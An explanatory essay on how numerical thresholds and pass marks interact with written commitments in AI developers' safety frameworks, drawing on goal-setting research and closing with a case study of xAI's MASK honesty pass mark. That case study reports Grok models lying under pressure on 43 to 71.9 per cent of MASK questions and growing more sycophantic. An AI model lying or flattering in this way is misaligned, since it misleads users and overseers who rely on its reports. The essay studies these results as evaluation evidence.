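# How numerical targets interact with written commitments in AI developers' safety frameworks

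## What are safety frameworks, written commitments and numerical targets?

A safety framework is a document in which an AI developer sets out how it will test its most capable models for severe risks and how it will keep those risks at a level it considers acceptable. The risks include help with building biological or chemical weapons, cyberattacks on critical infrastructure, and AI systems that speed up AI research itself. A typical framework combines written commitments with numbers, such as the capability level at which stronger protections are required or the maximum number of months between tests. Developers also work to numerical targets that aren't in any framework, such as a release date or a number of daily users. Written commitments and numerical targets can support each other or conflict, and when they conflict, someone at the company has to choose between them.

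### How the frameworks arose

METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI models can do and how dangerous that might be, introduced the idea of safety frameworks in 2023, according to its *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, was the first developer to try it, with its Responsible Scaling Policy of 19 September 2023. The policy defined levels of model capability and attached sets of safeguards to them, called AI Safety Levels (ASLs). According to *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, by the research centre GovAI, Anthropic also committed to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before reaching the next level. OpenAI followed with its Preparedness Framework and Google DeepMind with its Frontier Safety Framework. METR's first comparison of such policies, in August 2024, covered these three.

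By then governments had taken up the idea. At the AI Seoul Summit in May 2024, the United Kingdom and South Korea announced that sixteen organisations had agreed to a common list of undertakings, archived by AGORA as *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024). Each signatory promised to publish a safety framework before the next summit, in France, and to set thresholds above which a severe risk would be intolerable unless the developer reduced it. If no safeguard could keep the risk below the threshold, the signatory would not develop or deploy the model. Companies could define a threshold by what a model can do, by an estimate of risk, by the safeguards in place or by the setting of use, provided an assessor could tell whether a model had crossed it.

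Four more companies signed later. In December 2025 METR counted twelve developers with a published framework: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Magic, Naver, Meta, G42, Cohere, Microsoft, Amazon, xAI and NVIDIA. A companion list, METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, named six signatories that had published nothing (01.AI, Inflection AI, Minimax, Mistral AI, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu AI). IBM had only summarised its existing practices, and Samsung had written a framework for AI that runs on its devices. Some of these companies still had no full framework in the summer of 2026. In the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), a graded comparison of nine developers, the reviewers urged Mistral and Z.ai (Zhipu's new name) to publish one, and made the same request of Alibaba Cloud and DeepSeek.

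The published frameworks differ in what they contain. METR found capability thresholds in nine of the twelve, conditions for halting deployment in nine, and conditions for halting development in eight. Even so, GovAI counts the frameworks among the foundations of the newer AI laws in California, New York and the European Union.

### One promise, from threshold to decision

Safety frameworks usually work through if-then commitments, which are promises to take a stated action if a model reaches a stated threshold. Anthropic's rule on weapons of mass destruction, as it stood in May 2025, is one example.

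The definition of the CBRN-3 threshold, which covered chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, contained no number. A model would reach the threshold if it could "significantly help" people with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make or obtain such a weapon and use it.

The numbers come from tests. No company can ask novices to build a weapon and count the successes, so it measures proxies, which stand in for the ability it fears. METR reports that Anthropic ran uplift trials for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which look at how much access to the model helps a novice. Anthropic also examined how far the model could automate the work of acquiring a pathogen, and scored its answers on LAB-Bench, a public biology benchmark.

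If the evidence indicated that a model had crossed the threshold, Anthropic was committed to applying a set of safeguards called ASL-3. Some were security measures, mainly against theft of the model's weights, the learned parameters that make up the model. The others covered how the model was used, and in plans that Anthropic published in October 2024 they had four layers: controls on who gets which kind of access, classifiers that screen requests and answers in real time, slower monitoring afterwards, and a rapid response when someone finds a jailbreak, a way of prompting the model that gets around its protections.

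Under the May 2025 version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, the company could deploy a model if its abilities were "sufficiently far away" from the threshold for the existing, weaker safeguards to be enough. It could also deploy a model that had passed the threshold if the ASL-3 safeguards were in place and a follow-up assessment had confirmed that the model needed nothing stronger.

The commitments are written in words, and the tests produce numbers. Someone at the company must then judge what a test score means for phrases like "significantly help" or "sufficiently far away" before it can inform a decision. Other developers use the same basic structure with different terms. OpenAI requires safeguards before deployment once a model reaches the level it calls High, and also during development once a model reaches the level it calls Critical. Google DeepMind uses the term Critical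 Capability Levels.

### Three kinds of numerical target

From here on, a numerical target means any figure that a developer uses to guide its decisions, whether a capability threshold, a pass mark or an operating target.

A capability threshold is a level of model ability, or of AI-driven research speed, that triggers stronger safeguards or a new risk assessment. Many thresholds, such as CBRN-3, are defined in words. The best-known numerical one concerns the automation of AI research and is in version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which took effect on 8 July 2026. Anthropic will treat this threshold as met if its models could replace its entire research and engineering staff at a competitive cost, which it takes to mean within a factor of five. It will also treat the threshold as met if it observes or expects "double the rate of progress" in overall AI capabilities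 and automated research plausibly accounts for much of the doubling.

Doubling the rate of progress here means making as much progress in one year as two years would bring at the ordinary pace. In Anthropic's example, developers in a normal year use three times as much computing power and their algorithms become three times as efficient, so effective computing power grows by a factor of 3 × 3 = 9. Two such years give 9 × 9 = 81, so a doubled rate means growth by a factor of about 81 in a single year. Doubling researchers' productivity would not count by itself, because twice the input may not produce twice the progress.

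Even a figure this precise leaves room for judgment, mostly in the word "expects". On 10 November 2026, Anthropic stated in an amendment to its share prospectus that it had met the threshold. Zinner points out in *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (2026) that the company based this on what it expected of future models and on its overall rate of progress, not on what it had observed in current models. Five days earlier, METR had called it plausible, in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), that the company's mid-July models were already over the threshold.

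A pass mark is a score on a safety test that a model must reach before the developer deploys it. Some frameworks call it a risk acceptance criterion. METR singles out the frameworks of xAI, which makes the Grok models, and Magic for relying heavily on quantitative benchmarks, unlike most others. But a score is fully a pass mark only if failing it stops the release. Reviewers for the Future of Life Institute criticized xAI on this point because they found no procedure connecting a breached threshold to a decision about deployment.

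An operating target is a business or scheduling figure, such as revenue, daily users or a release date. For example, Anthropic had planned to begin pre-training its next model in November 2026. Pre-training is the long first stage in which a model learns from a large amount of text. According to a Reuters report in The Straits Times, *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI*, the company moved the start to January, a delay of at least six weeks, to work on security and safeguards. This account comes from the chief executive, who described the delay as voluntary and not prompted by any incident.

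### What the numbers are for

A developer could write its whole framework in qualitative terms, and some nearly do. The case for including numbers is that they help later, when a finished model is awaiting release and people inside the company disagree about it. *Thresholds for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (2025), a brief from the Frontier Model Forum, the industry's own safety body, argues that a threshold set in advance gives staff and outside overseers a standard to apply, and that without one, decisions about safety measures become more ad hoc and it gets harder to weigh risks against benefits.

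Numerical targets also make it possible to detect a lapse. In October 2024 Anthropic reviewed its first year under the policy and disclosed that it had finished one round of tests three days after the end of a three-month interval. If the policy had required only "regular testing", nobody could have stated the breach so exactly, and probably nobody would have noticed it. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), an assessment of twelve developers, found many commitments so vague that a reader could not predict what the company would do or check afterwards whether it had kept its word. A company that adopted every leading practice its peers already use would score 54 per cent on the assessment's scale, three times the current median.

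The figures that are easiest to check tend to be the least direct measures of harm. The Frontier Model Forum compares several types. Developers can easily measure the computing power that goes into a model, but it is a poor guide to danger because better algorithms can produce a risky model with less of it. An estimate of risk, such as the probability of an event that kills a given number of people, would be more direct, but nobody can yet make one reliably. Most frameworks use capability thresholds, largely because these are more closely tied to risk than computing power is and easier to measure than risk itself, though the Forum still calls them "an indirect proxy for risk".

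Not every developer wants more precision. Microsoft defends qualitative thresholds in its framework because they leave flexibility while the science is young. Anthropic has removed some figures it once used, including a requirement to test with a sixfold safety margin in computing power. It argued that nobody could confidently say how large the margin should be. Reviewers for the Future of Life Institute, however, advise Anthropic to replace its qualitative thresholds with quantitative ones. Being exact doesn't make an arbitrary margin safer, but a company that removes one also removes a standard that outsiders could have held it to.

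### How firmly a promise binds

A written commitment is any statement, in a framework or another public document, that the developer will or will not do something. These commitments vary in strength, and version 3.4 of Anthropic's framework contains commitments of every strength. The table ranks them from strongest to weakest, by how far an outsider could later hold the company to account for them.

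| Grade | Wording in the policy | What would count as a breach |
|---|---|---|
| "Will" | "We will publish a Risk Report every 3-6 months" | Seven months without a report |
| Publicly graded goal | "not hard commitments but rather public goals" | Hiding a missed goal; missing it is no breach |
| "Aim to" | "aim to minimize redactions" | Signs that the company made no real effort |
| Recommendation to the industry | "A frontier developer should make a strong argument" | Nothing that Anthropic does alone |
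| "May" | "we may provide public notice" | Nothing |

The graded goal ranks above "aim to" because it comes with a date and a stated way of judging success. The order of the bottom two rows is debatable. A recommendation describes good conduct, so critics can measure the company against it, even though Anthropic writes that it cannot commit to following its recommendations unilaterally. "May" only says that the company is free to do something.

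Even a commitment that uses the word "will" can include exceptions. Anthropic says it will keep its practices in line with the safeguards it describes in its risk reports, or else track and report the changes. It also says it will delay development if it holds a clear lead with a highly capable model and lacks a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, but only as long as it believes the lead is significant. Many commitments apply only once the company itself determines that some condition holds.

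A commitment can also be weak even when it includes a precise number. xAI introduces its framework as a set of quantitative thresholds, metrics and procedures that it "may utilize", so it has promised very little, however exact the thresholds are.

### What counts as an override

An override is a decision that follows a number when the written commitment, read in its plain sense, requires something else. Suppose a developer has promised to release a model only after minimizing the risk of misuse. The model scores just above the pass mark on a refusal test, but the company's own testers keep getting dangerous answers out of it with simple tricks. Releasing the model because the score is good enough would be an override. So would releasing it because the launch date had arrived.

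Openly changing a policy is different from overriding it. In February, Anthropic (2026) announced a complete rewrite of its framework and published the new text, so anyone could compare it with the old one. Critics may think the new commitment is worse, but a later decision that complies with it does not override it.

Companies also break promises for reasons unrelated to a numerical target. In the same 2024 review, Anthropic admitted that some of its tests had lacked basic techniques for drawing out a model's full ability, such as letting it try a question several times and keeping the best answer. The company did not attribute this to any target. The tests that ran three days late are closer to the reverse of an override because, by Anthropic's account, the teams exceeded the promised interval in order to test better. Anthropic then lengthened the interval to six months, explaining that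 under the shorter one staff had tested frequently at the expense of testing thoroughly. The explanation is believable, though a longer interval is also easier to meet.

Finally, a developer can meet a numerical target that serves its purpose. In February 2026 Anthropic set a goal of building, by 1 January 2027, an in-house method of finding jailbreaks at least as good as the combined efforts of all participants in its bug bounty, which pays outsiders for flaws they find. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* records the goal as complete on 6 October. Meeting that target comes very close to serving its purpose, as long as the comparison with the bug bounty participants was fair, though Anthropic made that comparison itself.

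## How can a number displace the commitment it was meant to serve?

A number that a developer adds to a promise to make release decisions easier can end up displacing the promise, by any of four routes:

- Substitution: people take meeting the number as meeting the principle behind it.
- Favourable measurement: people choose the test, the sample or the reading of the result so that the number comes out right.
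- Rewriting: the company changes the number or the promise just as it is about to bind.
- Outweighing: a different target carries stronger rewards, and people follow that one.

A number can displace a commitment in several ways, and more than one can affect the same decision. None of them requires anyone to intend to break a promise. Most of the evidence comes from economics, psychology, accounting and public services, where people have worked to targets for much longer than AI developers have.

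### Goodhart's law and Campbell's law

The best-known statement of the problem comes from monetary policy. In the 1970s central banks tried to steer their economies by controlling measures of the money supply, which had until then been useful predictors. At a conference in Sydney in 1975, the British economist Charles Goodhart remarked that "any observed statistical regularity will tend to collapse" once someone puts pressure on it "for control purposes" (1975 text, quoted by Takeda and Ueda). His later account, reposted as *Goodhart's Law* (2018), says he meant this as a "humorous, throwaway line". He made the remark because, although he would have expected some weakening after the oil shock and inflation of 1973–74, the breakdown seemed worst for the measures that central banks had chosen as targets.

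The same thing can happen to a safety test without any dishonesty. Suppose models that refuse more of a test's dangerous requests are usually harder to misuse. Engineers then train the next model on requests much like those in the test. Its score improves, but mainly because of that practice, and a user who phrases a dangerous request differently may get a harmful answer as easily as before.

Campbell's law, named after the American psychologist Donald Campbell, holds that the more a society relies on a quantitative indicator to make decisions, the more pressure people will put on the indicator, and the more likely it is to "distort and corrupt the social processes it is intended to monitor". One of Campbell's examples resembles a familiar problem in AI testing. Schools in Texarkana brought in contractors to teach children who had fallen behind, and the contractors' pay depended on each pupil's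 gain on an achievement test. The contractors taught the answers to specific questions on the final test. The scores lost their value as a measure of learning, and the teaching suffered.

Both laws describe tendencies, and neither predicts how often or how badly a number will fail. Campbell called his evidence mostly anecdotal. He also thought that some indicators, such as the US cost-of-living index, seemed relatively immune and that researchers should find out why.

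### Substitution

A number usually displaces a commitment gradually. A refusal score goes into status reports and launch checklists because it is much easier to report than a judgment about risk. After a few launches, everyone at the launch meeting knows the score and the pass mark, but they no longer ask whether the company has minimised the risk of misuse. If a tester then finds an easy jailbreak, the checklist has nowhere to record it. xAI's pass marks are an obvious place to look for this among AI developers.

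Accounting researchers use the term surrogation for when managers forget that a performance measure is an imperfect proxy and "act as though the measures were the construct of interest" (Choi, Hecht and Tayler, 2012, *Lost in Translation*). A hotel manager might, for example, start out wanting satisfied guests and end up wanting high survey scores. Choi and colleagues drew on attribute substitution, a psychological theory that people faced with a hard question answer an easier one instead. They predicted that surrogation would be more common when a firm pays managers on a single measure of a strategic goal than when it pays them on several measures of the same goal, and two experiments supported this.

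The result makes sense if several measures sometimes disagree. A manager whose refusal score is improving while outsiders report more jailbreaks has to think about what both figures are for. Campbell assumed that several imperfect indicators would do better than one, though he noted that others doubted it. The experiments give his assumption some support, but they only compared how common surrogation was under each pay scheme, so they don't show that adding measures eliminates it.

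### Favourable measurement

A developer that tests refusals has to decide which prompts to include, which version of the model to test, how many times to try each prompt and how to grade an answer that is only partly harmful. Each choice can change the score, and there is usually more than one reasonable option. When the team makes some of these choices after seeing a result, it looks for errors, such as an ambiguous prompt or an answer the grader misread, only if the score is a failing one. It therefore corrects the mistakes that hurt its result and leaves the ones that helped, so the published number is too favourable even though every correction was justified. If a threshold depends on an estimate, as Anthropic's acceleration threshold does, staff make these choices when they interpret the evidence.

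Even a team that grades every answer correctly can get a misleading pass by testing several versions of a model. Suppose a model passes if fewer than 5 per cent of its answers to 400 prompts are harmful, which means 19 or fewer. A model whose true rate is 6 per cent, across all the prompts the test could have included, ought to fail.

On average this model will give 400 × 0.06 = 24 harmful answers, but the count depends on which prompts happen to be in the sample. If the prompts are independent random draws, the count X follows a binomial distribution, and the chance of a pass is the sum of the probabilities of every count from 0 to 19:

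P(X ≤ 19) = Σ C(400, k) × 0.06^k × 0.94^(400 − k), for k = 0 to 19, ≈ 0.17

Here C(400, k) is the number of ways to pick which k of the 400 prompts get a harmful answer. A bell curve gives nearly the same figure and is easier to check by hand. Its average is 400 × 0.06 = 24, and its standard deviation is √(400 × 0.06 × 0.94) ≈ 4.75. The cut-off is 19.5, halfway between the highest passing count, 19, and the lowest failing count, 20. This cut-off is (24 − 19.5) / 4.75 ≈ 0.95 standard deviations below the average, and about 17 per cent of a bell curve lies below that point.

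Now suppose that the company has five candidate models, each with a true rate of 6 per cent, and tests each on its own fresh sample. A single candidate fails with probability 1 − 0.17 = 0.83. The rest is short:

P(all five fail) = 0.83^5 ≈ 0.39

P(at least one passes) = 1 − 0.39 = 0.61

A company that releases whichever candidate passed will have a genuine test result to publish, even though all five models were equally unsafe. With ten candidates, the chance of at least one pass rises to about 85 per cent. Someone who sees only the passing score can't tell how many other candidates were tested.

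Real candidates are often successive versions of one model, and a company may test them all on the same prompts. They would then tend to pass or fail together, and the chance of at least one lucky pass would be between 17 and 61 per cent. A larger test would also reduce lucky passes. With 4,000 prompts instead of 400, a single model with a true rate of 6 per cent would pass only about 0.3 per cent of the time. The company could also keep the small test but require the winning candidate to pass again on fresh prompts, which would cut the chance of releasing one of the five to roughly 10 per cent.

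### When people check their own results

So far, nobody in the example has lied. Schweitzer, Ordóñez and Douma (2004), in *Goal Setting as a Motivator of Unethical Behavior*, studied what people do when they miss a goal but could falsely claim to have met it. They gave 154 undergraduates seven one-minute rounds to make words out of seven letters. One group was told to do its best. A second had a goal of nine words per round but wasn't paid for meeting it, and a third had the same goal and was paid $2 for each round in which they met it. The goal was hard, since nine words matched the 90th percentile of performance in a pilot.

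Afterwards the students checked their own words, with Scrabble dictionaries and plenty of time, and recorded on a separate sheet whether they had reached nine words in each round. The experimenters left the room, and students in the paid group took their own winnings from an envelope. The setup suggested to the students that nobody could compare their claims with their words, but an extra round with different letters for each student let the researchers match the two without learning anyone's name.

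| Group | Students | Claimed nine words falsely at least once | False claims in rounds with exactly eight valid words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do your best | 57 | 10.5% | 4 of 27 (15%) |
| Goal, no money | 44 | 22.7% | 10 of 29 (34%) |
| Goal and $2 per round | 53 | 30.2% | 16 of 33 (48%) |

Students made the most false claims when they narrowly missed the goal. Those with a goal who were honest in some rounds and not in others averaged 5.00 words in the honest rounds and 7.46 in the others. Carelessness doesn't explain the false claims well, because careless students should have understated their results as often as they overstated them, and the groups with goals mostly overstated. Students were also much more willing to take money they hadn't earned once they had recorded a claim that justified it. Only one student took money for a round he or she admitted missing, and the amount was a single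 dollar.

The study has limits. Most students in every group were honest throughout. The difference between the paid and unpaid goal groups was not statistically significant, and the difference between the unpaid goal group and the do-your-best group was only narrowly significant, on a one-sided test. Schweitzer and colleagues also warn that their setting was unusually anonymous and that goals may not encourage much cheating where others can see the results.

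### The eight-minute ambulance target

Between 2001 and 2005, National Health Service trusts in England, the bodies that run its hospitals and ambulances, received public annual ratings of zero to three stars. Bevan and Hood (2006), in *Have targets improved performance in the English NHS?*, describe this system as "naming and shaming". For ambulance trusts, the main challenge was to reach 75 per cent of category A calls, the most urgent kind, within eight minutes, according to *Hitting and missing targets by ambulance services for emergency calls*. The old standard had been 50 per cent of all emergency calls within seven or eight minutes. A trust that underachieved against the new target got two penalty points, and one that fell far enough short got six, which meant zero stars however well it did on everything else.

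In *What's Measured Is What Matters* (2006), Bevan and Hood argue that governing by targets assumes that a part can stand for the whole, which they call synecdoche, and that problems of measurement and gaming don't matter. Both assumptions could fail here. Arriving quickly is only one part of good emergency care, and an ambulance service could in principle raise its figure without reaching patients sooner, by starting the clock later or moving awkward calls out of category A.

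*Have targets improved performance in the English NHS?* found that reported performance on the key targets improved across the health service, but also found signs that some trusts had manipulated data to achieve this. It is impossible to tell from the published figures alone how much of the improvement was real. Hood (2006), in *Gaming in targetworld*, used documents and interviews with high-level officials to examine whether British targets had reproduced the gaming once associated with Soviet planning, and concluded that all the classic types were present. Campbell had also used the Soviet case, describing how a nail factory with a target for total weight would make only its largest nails, while one with a target for the number of nails would make only its smallest.

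### Rewriting

An ambulance trust couldn't change the eight-minute response target because the government set it. AI developers usually write both the commitment and the numerical target, so they can change either.

A number might displace a commitment in the following way. A model approaches a threshold, and the safeguards it would require are expensive or not ready. Staff examine the threshold more closely than they did when it was far away and find real flaws, which any threshold has. The company then publishes a revised policy that raises the threshold, or keeps the threshold but promises less once a model crosses it. The release complies with the policy in force. If the company made the change openly, the release isn't an override in the sense used here, but the old commitment still didn't affect the decision it was written for. Several rewrites of AI safety policies raise the question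 of whether this has happened.

Sometimes a developer is right to revise a threshold. Gerald Bouey, the governor of the Bank of Canada, is supposed to have said of his bank's experience, "We did not leave the monetary targets; rather they left us." A central bank gains nothing by setting policy by a measure that no longer predicts anything useful, and the same is true of a safety test that every model passes. But it is hard for an outsider to tell whether a company's reason for revising a threshold was good or just convenient, because the company will publish much the same explanation either way.

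Research from other fields offers little help with this route. The students in Schweitzer's study could lie about reaching the goal of nine words, but they couldn't change it to eight. *On Good Scholarship, Goal Setting, and Scholars Gone Wild* (Ordóñez, Schweitzer and colleagues, 2009) lists how people manipulate goal setting for their own benefit among the questions researchers still had to address.

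### Outweighing

A growth target usually comes with a figure that managers can watch every day, a person whose career depends on it, and often a bonus. A promise to minimise risk may have none of these. When the two conflict, the loss from a delay is certain and immediate, while the harm from a slightly higher risk is uncertain and may fall on people outside the company. Managers may also resolve the conflict gradually, by cutting a week of testing or postponing a safeguard, so that no single decision looks like abandoning the promise. ChatGPT's growth target is the AI case to compare with this description.

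In 2002 General Motors held 28.2 per cent of the American market for cars and light trucks and set a goal of 29 per cent. Its executives wore pins with the number 29 on them. Ordóñez and colleagues recount that the company expanded its interest-free loans and no-down-payment offers to reach the goal, and lost money on each vehicle. In the early 1990s Sears set difficult goals for the advisers in its car repair shops, and its customers suffered. Schweitzer and colleagues report that California regulators found unnecessary repairs 90 per cent of the time, and that the company's chairman admitted that the goals had created an environment "where mistakes did occur".

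These are anecdotes, and companies in trouble have many problems at once. The Sears case is closer to an AI developer's situation, because customers relied on the advisers' honesty much as the public relies on a developer's safety promise. Removing bonuses might not be enough to prevent false claims, because participants in the word experiment also made more of them when given a goal with no money attached.

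### The case for goal setting

The defenders of goal setting have much more evidence than its critics. Edwin Locke and Gary Latham, the psychologists most closely associated with the theory, reviewed nearly 400 studies in a 1990 book. The great majority showed that specific, difficult goals improved performance, in tasks as different as solving puzzles, sewing and welding. In *Goals Gone Wild*, Ordóñez, Schweitzer and colleagues (2009) accept that result but argue that managers prescribe goals too freely and that the side effects are systematic.

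Locke and Latham answered the same year in *Has goal setting gone wild, or have its attackers abandoned good scholarship?* (2009). According to their opponents' rejoinder, they described the evidence of harm as "largely anecdotes" and argued that a few causal studies couldn't outweigh the established benefits. They accepted the experiment on cheating with the words "fair enough, but is this a typical finding?" They also pointed out that they had been among the first to warn managers about the dangers of goals.

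Ordóñez and colleagues agreed that the finding was not typical and replied that this was their point, because most experiments on goals give participants no opportunity to cheat, take unhealthy risks or neglect something that nobody is measuring, and so can't detect these harms. That is a good answer to the claim that the harm is rare, but it doesn't show that the harm is common. The critics themselves call laboratories "weak instruments" for measuring how strong an effect is in real organisations. Latham and Locke replied again in the same issue of the journal, but neither side settled how common the harm is.

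Later experiments have not settled whether high goals lead people to cheat, either. *The dark side of consecutive high performance goals* tested whether a series of demanding goals wears down people's self-control. The experiment compared high, low, rising, falling and do-your-best goals among 159 undergraduates and found more cheaters among those given high goals, according to Quartz's *Setting too many stretch goals can backfire on managers*. Other preregistered experiments with larger samples have found inconsistent effects, depending on the kind of cheating and the setting.

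The defenders' evidence is a reason to keep numerical targets in safety frameworks. If specific goals make people work harder, a specific safety goal should too, as long as it measures something close to safety. The critics' evidence is relevant to who reports the result and how close the result was to the target.

### What carries over to AI developers

The arithmetic of the five candidates applies fully here. It depends on the sample size and the number of attempts, whether or not the people running the test are honest.

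The finding about near misses probably applies in part to AI developers. They often grade their own tests, as the students did, and a team whose score falls just short of a pass mark has only a small gap to explain away. Schweitzer and colleagues advise managers to be especially watchful when employees are close to a goal or a deadline, and a model launch often involves both. A developer that releases one model after another also sets its staff a series of demanding goals, although a study of students who spent an hour on word puzzles is weak evidence of how engineers behave after a year's work on a model.

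The percentages don't carry over to AI developers. The students were anonymous, had little at stake and hadn't chosen their goal. Schweitzer and colleagues say that goals people set for themselves might have different effects, and AI developers set most of their own. Developers' employees can also object, resign or talk to the press, and many of them care about the purpose of a safety test more than anyone would care about a word count. But a frontier developer also has far more to gain from passing a test than the students' $2.

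A larger gap in the evidence is that neither the word experiment nor the surrogation experiments put a number in conflict with a specific written promise that outsiders could read. The word experiment set a goal against ordinary honesty, and the surrogation experiments were about managers confusing a measure with a strategy. A written promise might restrain people, because a breach would be embarrassing, but it might also encourage them to look for a reading of the number that lets them say they kept the promise.

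An ambulance service records thousands of response times, so an auditor looking for this problem can search them for suspicious patterns, such as too many arrivals just inside eight minutes. An AI developer releases only a few major models a year, which is too few to show such a pattern. An outsider therefore has to examine each release decision separately and needs to know what the company tested, how many times it tried and what it had promised beforehand.

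## What does a safety pass mark guarantee?

At most, a pass mark guarantees that a released model passed one test, run the way the developer chose. It guarantees this only if a failing score stops the release. xAI is the best developer to examine because its framework contained two numerical pass marks for about ten months, and during that time the company published test scores that outsiders could compare with one of them.

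### How the marks came and went

xAI published a draft framework in February 2025 with most of the numbers left open. For six measures of dangerous knowledge or skill, the draft gave a threshold of "X%" and an example value. The example for the Virology Capabilities Test, which asks about practical problems in a virology lab, was 15 per cent. Expert virologists averaged 22.1 per cent on it and the best language models of the time scored 35.4 per cent, so a model could presumably have met the mark only by refusing many of the questions. For MASK, a test of honesty, the example was a lying rate below 50 per cent. xAI also suggested limits on how much a model values gaining power. The draft covered only future models, but it contained one strict rule: safeguards would be "adequate only if" Grok's results fell within the stated thresholds.

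xAI (2025) settled on two pass marks in the finished framework, dated 20 August. To be deployed, a model had to have a dishonesty rate below 1 in 2 on MASK. It also had to answer fewer than 1 in 20 restricted queries on an internal set of biology and chemistry questions, which xAI developed with the biosecurity organisation SecureBio. The MASK mark was simply the draft's example value. xAI dropped the limits on dangerous knowledge and on power-seeking, though it kept most of the knowledge tests as benchmarks without a mark. The biology and chemistry mark therefore limited what a model would answer, where the draft had limited how well it could score. xAI also removed the "adequate only if" rule and wrote instead that the need for some safeguards "may depend" on benchmark results. Both texts left room for a release whose expected benefits outweighed the risks that a benchmark had identified.

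xAI (2025) kept both marks in the version of 30 December, which it wrote to comply with a new California law. It added that reviews before deployment would include an assessment of benchmark results, but not that a failing result would block a release. One number became stricter. The August text had focused on misuse that could cause more than 100 deaths or $1 billion in damage, and the December text adopted the law's definition, which starts at death or serious injury to more than 50 people, or the same amount of damage.

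xAI (2026) then removed both marks from the version that took effect on 30 June 2026, along with every mention of MASK. The company now promises that it "will only proceed" if it determines that the risks are acceptable, and that the final decision will reflect "an overall judgment based on all the available evidence". This is firmer language than in August 2025, when xAI listed thresholds that it "may utilize". But xAI alone determines whether the condition is met, and although it refers to risk tiers and safety margins, it gives no figure for either.

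### What MASK measures

MASK (Model Alignment between Statements and Knowledge) is a set of 1,000 questions that test whether a model reports its beliefs faithfully when pressured to lie. According to xAI's *Grok 4 Model Card* (2025), testers first record the model's answer in a situation where a lie would be to its advantage. They then ask in a separate scenario to find out what the model believes, and compare the two. For example, a model playing a spokesman who must protect a company's reputation would count as lying if it denied a product recall that it described accurately when asked neutrally.

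The score is a simple fraction:

dishonesty rate = (questions on which the model has a consistent belief and explicitly contradicts it) / (all questions)

By this definition, a model hasn't lied if it dodges the question or if its neutral answers vary too much to show a belief. The rate is also weak evidence of how often a model lies in everyday use, because the questions are designed to tempt it to lie. A model with a rate of 43 per cent lied on about 430 of the 1,000 questions, and it could have lied on 499 and still passed.

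### How the Grok models scored

xAI publishes its results in model cards, which are reports on a model's abilities and safety tests. The table compares the MASK scores with the mark for five models whose cards appeared while the mark was in force.

| Model and setting | Date of card | Dishonesty on MASK | Below 50%? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4 | 20 August 2025 | 43% | Yes |
| Grok Code Fast 1 | 26 August 2025 | 71.9% | No |
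| Grok 4 Fast, with reasoning | 19 September 2025 | 47% | Yes |
| Grok 4 Fast, without reasoning | 19 September 2025 | 63% | No |
| Grok 4.1, with reasoning | 17 November 2025 | 49% | Yes |
| Grok 4.1, without reasoning | 17 November 2025 | 46% | Yes |
| Grok 4.20, single agent | 7 April 2026 | 27% | Yes, on a modified test |
| Grok 4.20, multi-agent | 7 April 2026 | Not reported | Unknown |

The clearest failure came six days after the date on the framework, when xAI's *Grok Code Fast 1 Model Card* (2025) reported the 71.9 per cent score without mentioning the pass mark. xAI said the result did not "currently pose serious concerns" because the model was for writing code and the company didn't expect many people to use it as a general assistant. This is partly reasonable, since a coding tool that would write a false press statement is unlikely to do much damage that way. But xAI also acknowledged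 that customers could use the model for general chat, and ran most of its usual safety tests for that reason. Programmers also rely on a coding agent to report truthfully what it changed and whether its tests passed. Microsoft's *Grok Code Fast 1* page warns that the company's own evaluations found the model less safe than others it offered through its Azure Direct service.

xAI's commitment was itself a number, and xAI departed from it because of a judgement about how people would use the model, so this wasn't a case of a number overriding a commitment. The framework's exception for releases with large benefits might have covered the decision, but xAI didn't invoke it in the card.

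Grok 4 Fast passed when it reasoned before answering and failed when it answered without reasoning. The framework didn't specify which setting had to pass. It did state that xAI uses the system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before a conversation, to tell its models not to deceive users. Yet xAI's *Grok 4 Fast Model Card* (2025) disclosed that the deployed prompt contained no explicit instruction of this kind. Adding a few lines about truthfulness cut the dishonesty rate from 47 to 21 per cent with reasoning, and from 63 to 54 per cent without it. xAI recommended such instructions to customers whose applications particularly needed a truthful model. The 47 per cent score already counted as a pass, so the pass mark gave xAI no reason to add them to its own prompt. That would fit substitution, but the card doesn't explain why xAI left the instructions out.

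### How much a near pass is worth

The score of 49 per cent in xAI's *Grok 4.1 Model Card* (2025) is just below the mark. Luck in the choice of questions matters here too. For a score near 50 per cent on 1,000 questions, the usual 95 per cent margin is:

standard error = √(0.49 × 0.51 / 1,000) ≈ 0.016

margin = 1.96 × 0.016 ≈ 0.031, or about 3 percentage points

Grok 4.1's rate across all possible questions of this kind could therefore plausibly be anywhere from 46 to 52 per cent. A model whose true rate was exactly 50 per cent would score 49 per cent or lower about 27 per cent of the time. Grok 4.1 met xAI's mark, which refers only to the score on MASK, but the result is weak evidence that the model lies less than half the time under similar pressure. Grok 4 Fast's 47 per cent is at the edge of the margin of error. Grok 4's pass and the two failures are too far from 50 per cent to be explained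 by sampling luck. This calculation treats the questions as independent draws, so if many of them are variations on a few scenarios, the true margin is wider.

A model can also get worse and still pass. Grok 4 had scored 43 per cent, and Grok 4.1 passed with a score six points worse. xAI wrote that honesty training had reduced Grok 4.1's lying, which may be true compared with the same model before that training. Between Grok 4 and Grok 4.1, the rate of sycophancy, the tendency to agree with a user's mistaken suggestion, rose from 7 per cent to 19 per cent with reasoning and 23 per cent without.

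### When the test changes

xAI's *Grok 4.20 System Card* (2026) reports that the 27 per cent score comes from "a modified version" of MASK, but doesn't describe the modification. It lists Grok 4's score as 43 per cent, the same figure as in August 2025, and concludes that the new model is significantly more honest. If that 43 per cent came from the original test, the comparison is between scores on two different tests. Grok 4.20 can also run as several agents working together. xAI gave no score for this mode because MASK replaces the system prompt, which interferes with each agent's instructions. That reason is sensible, but without a score, outsiders can't tell whether one of the two released modes met the mark.

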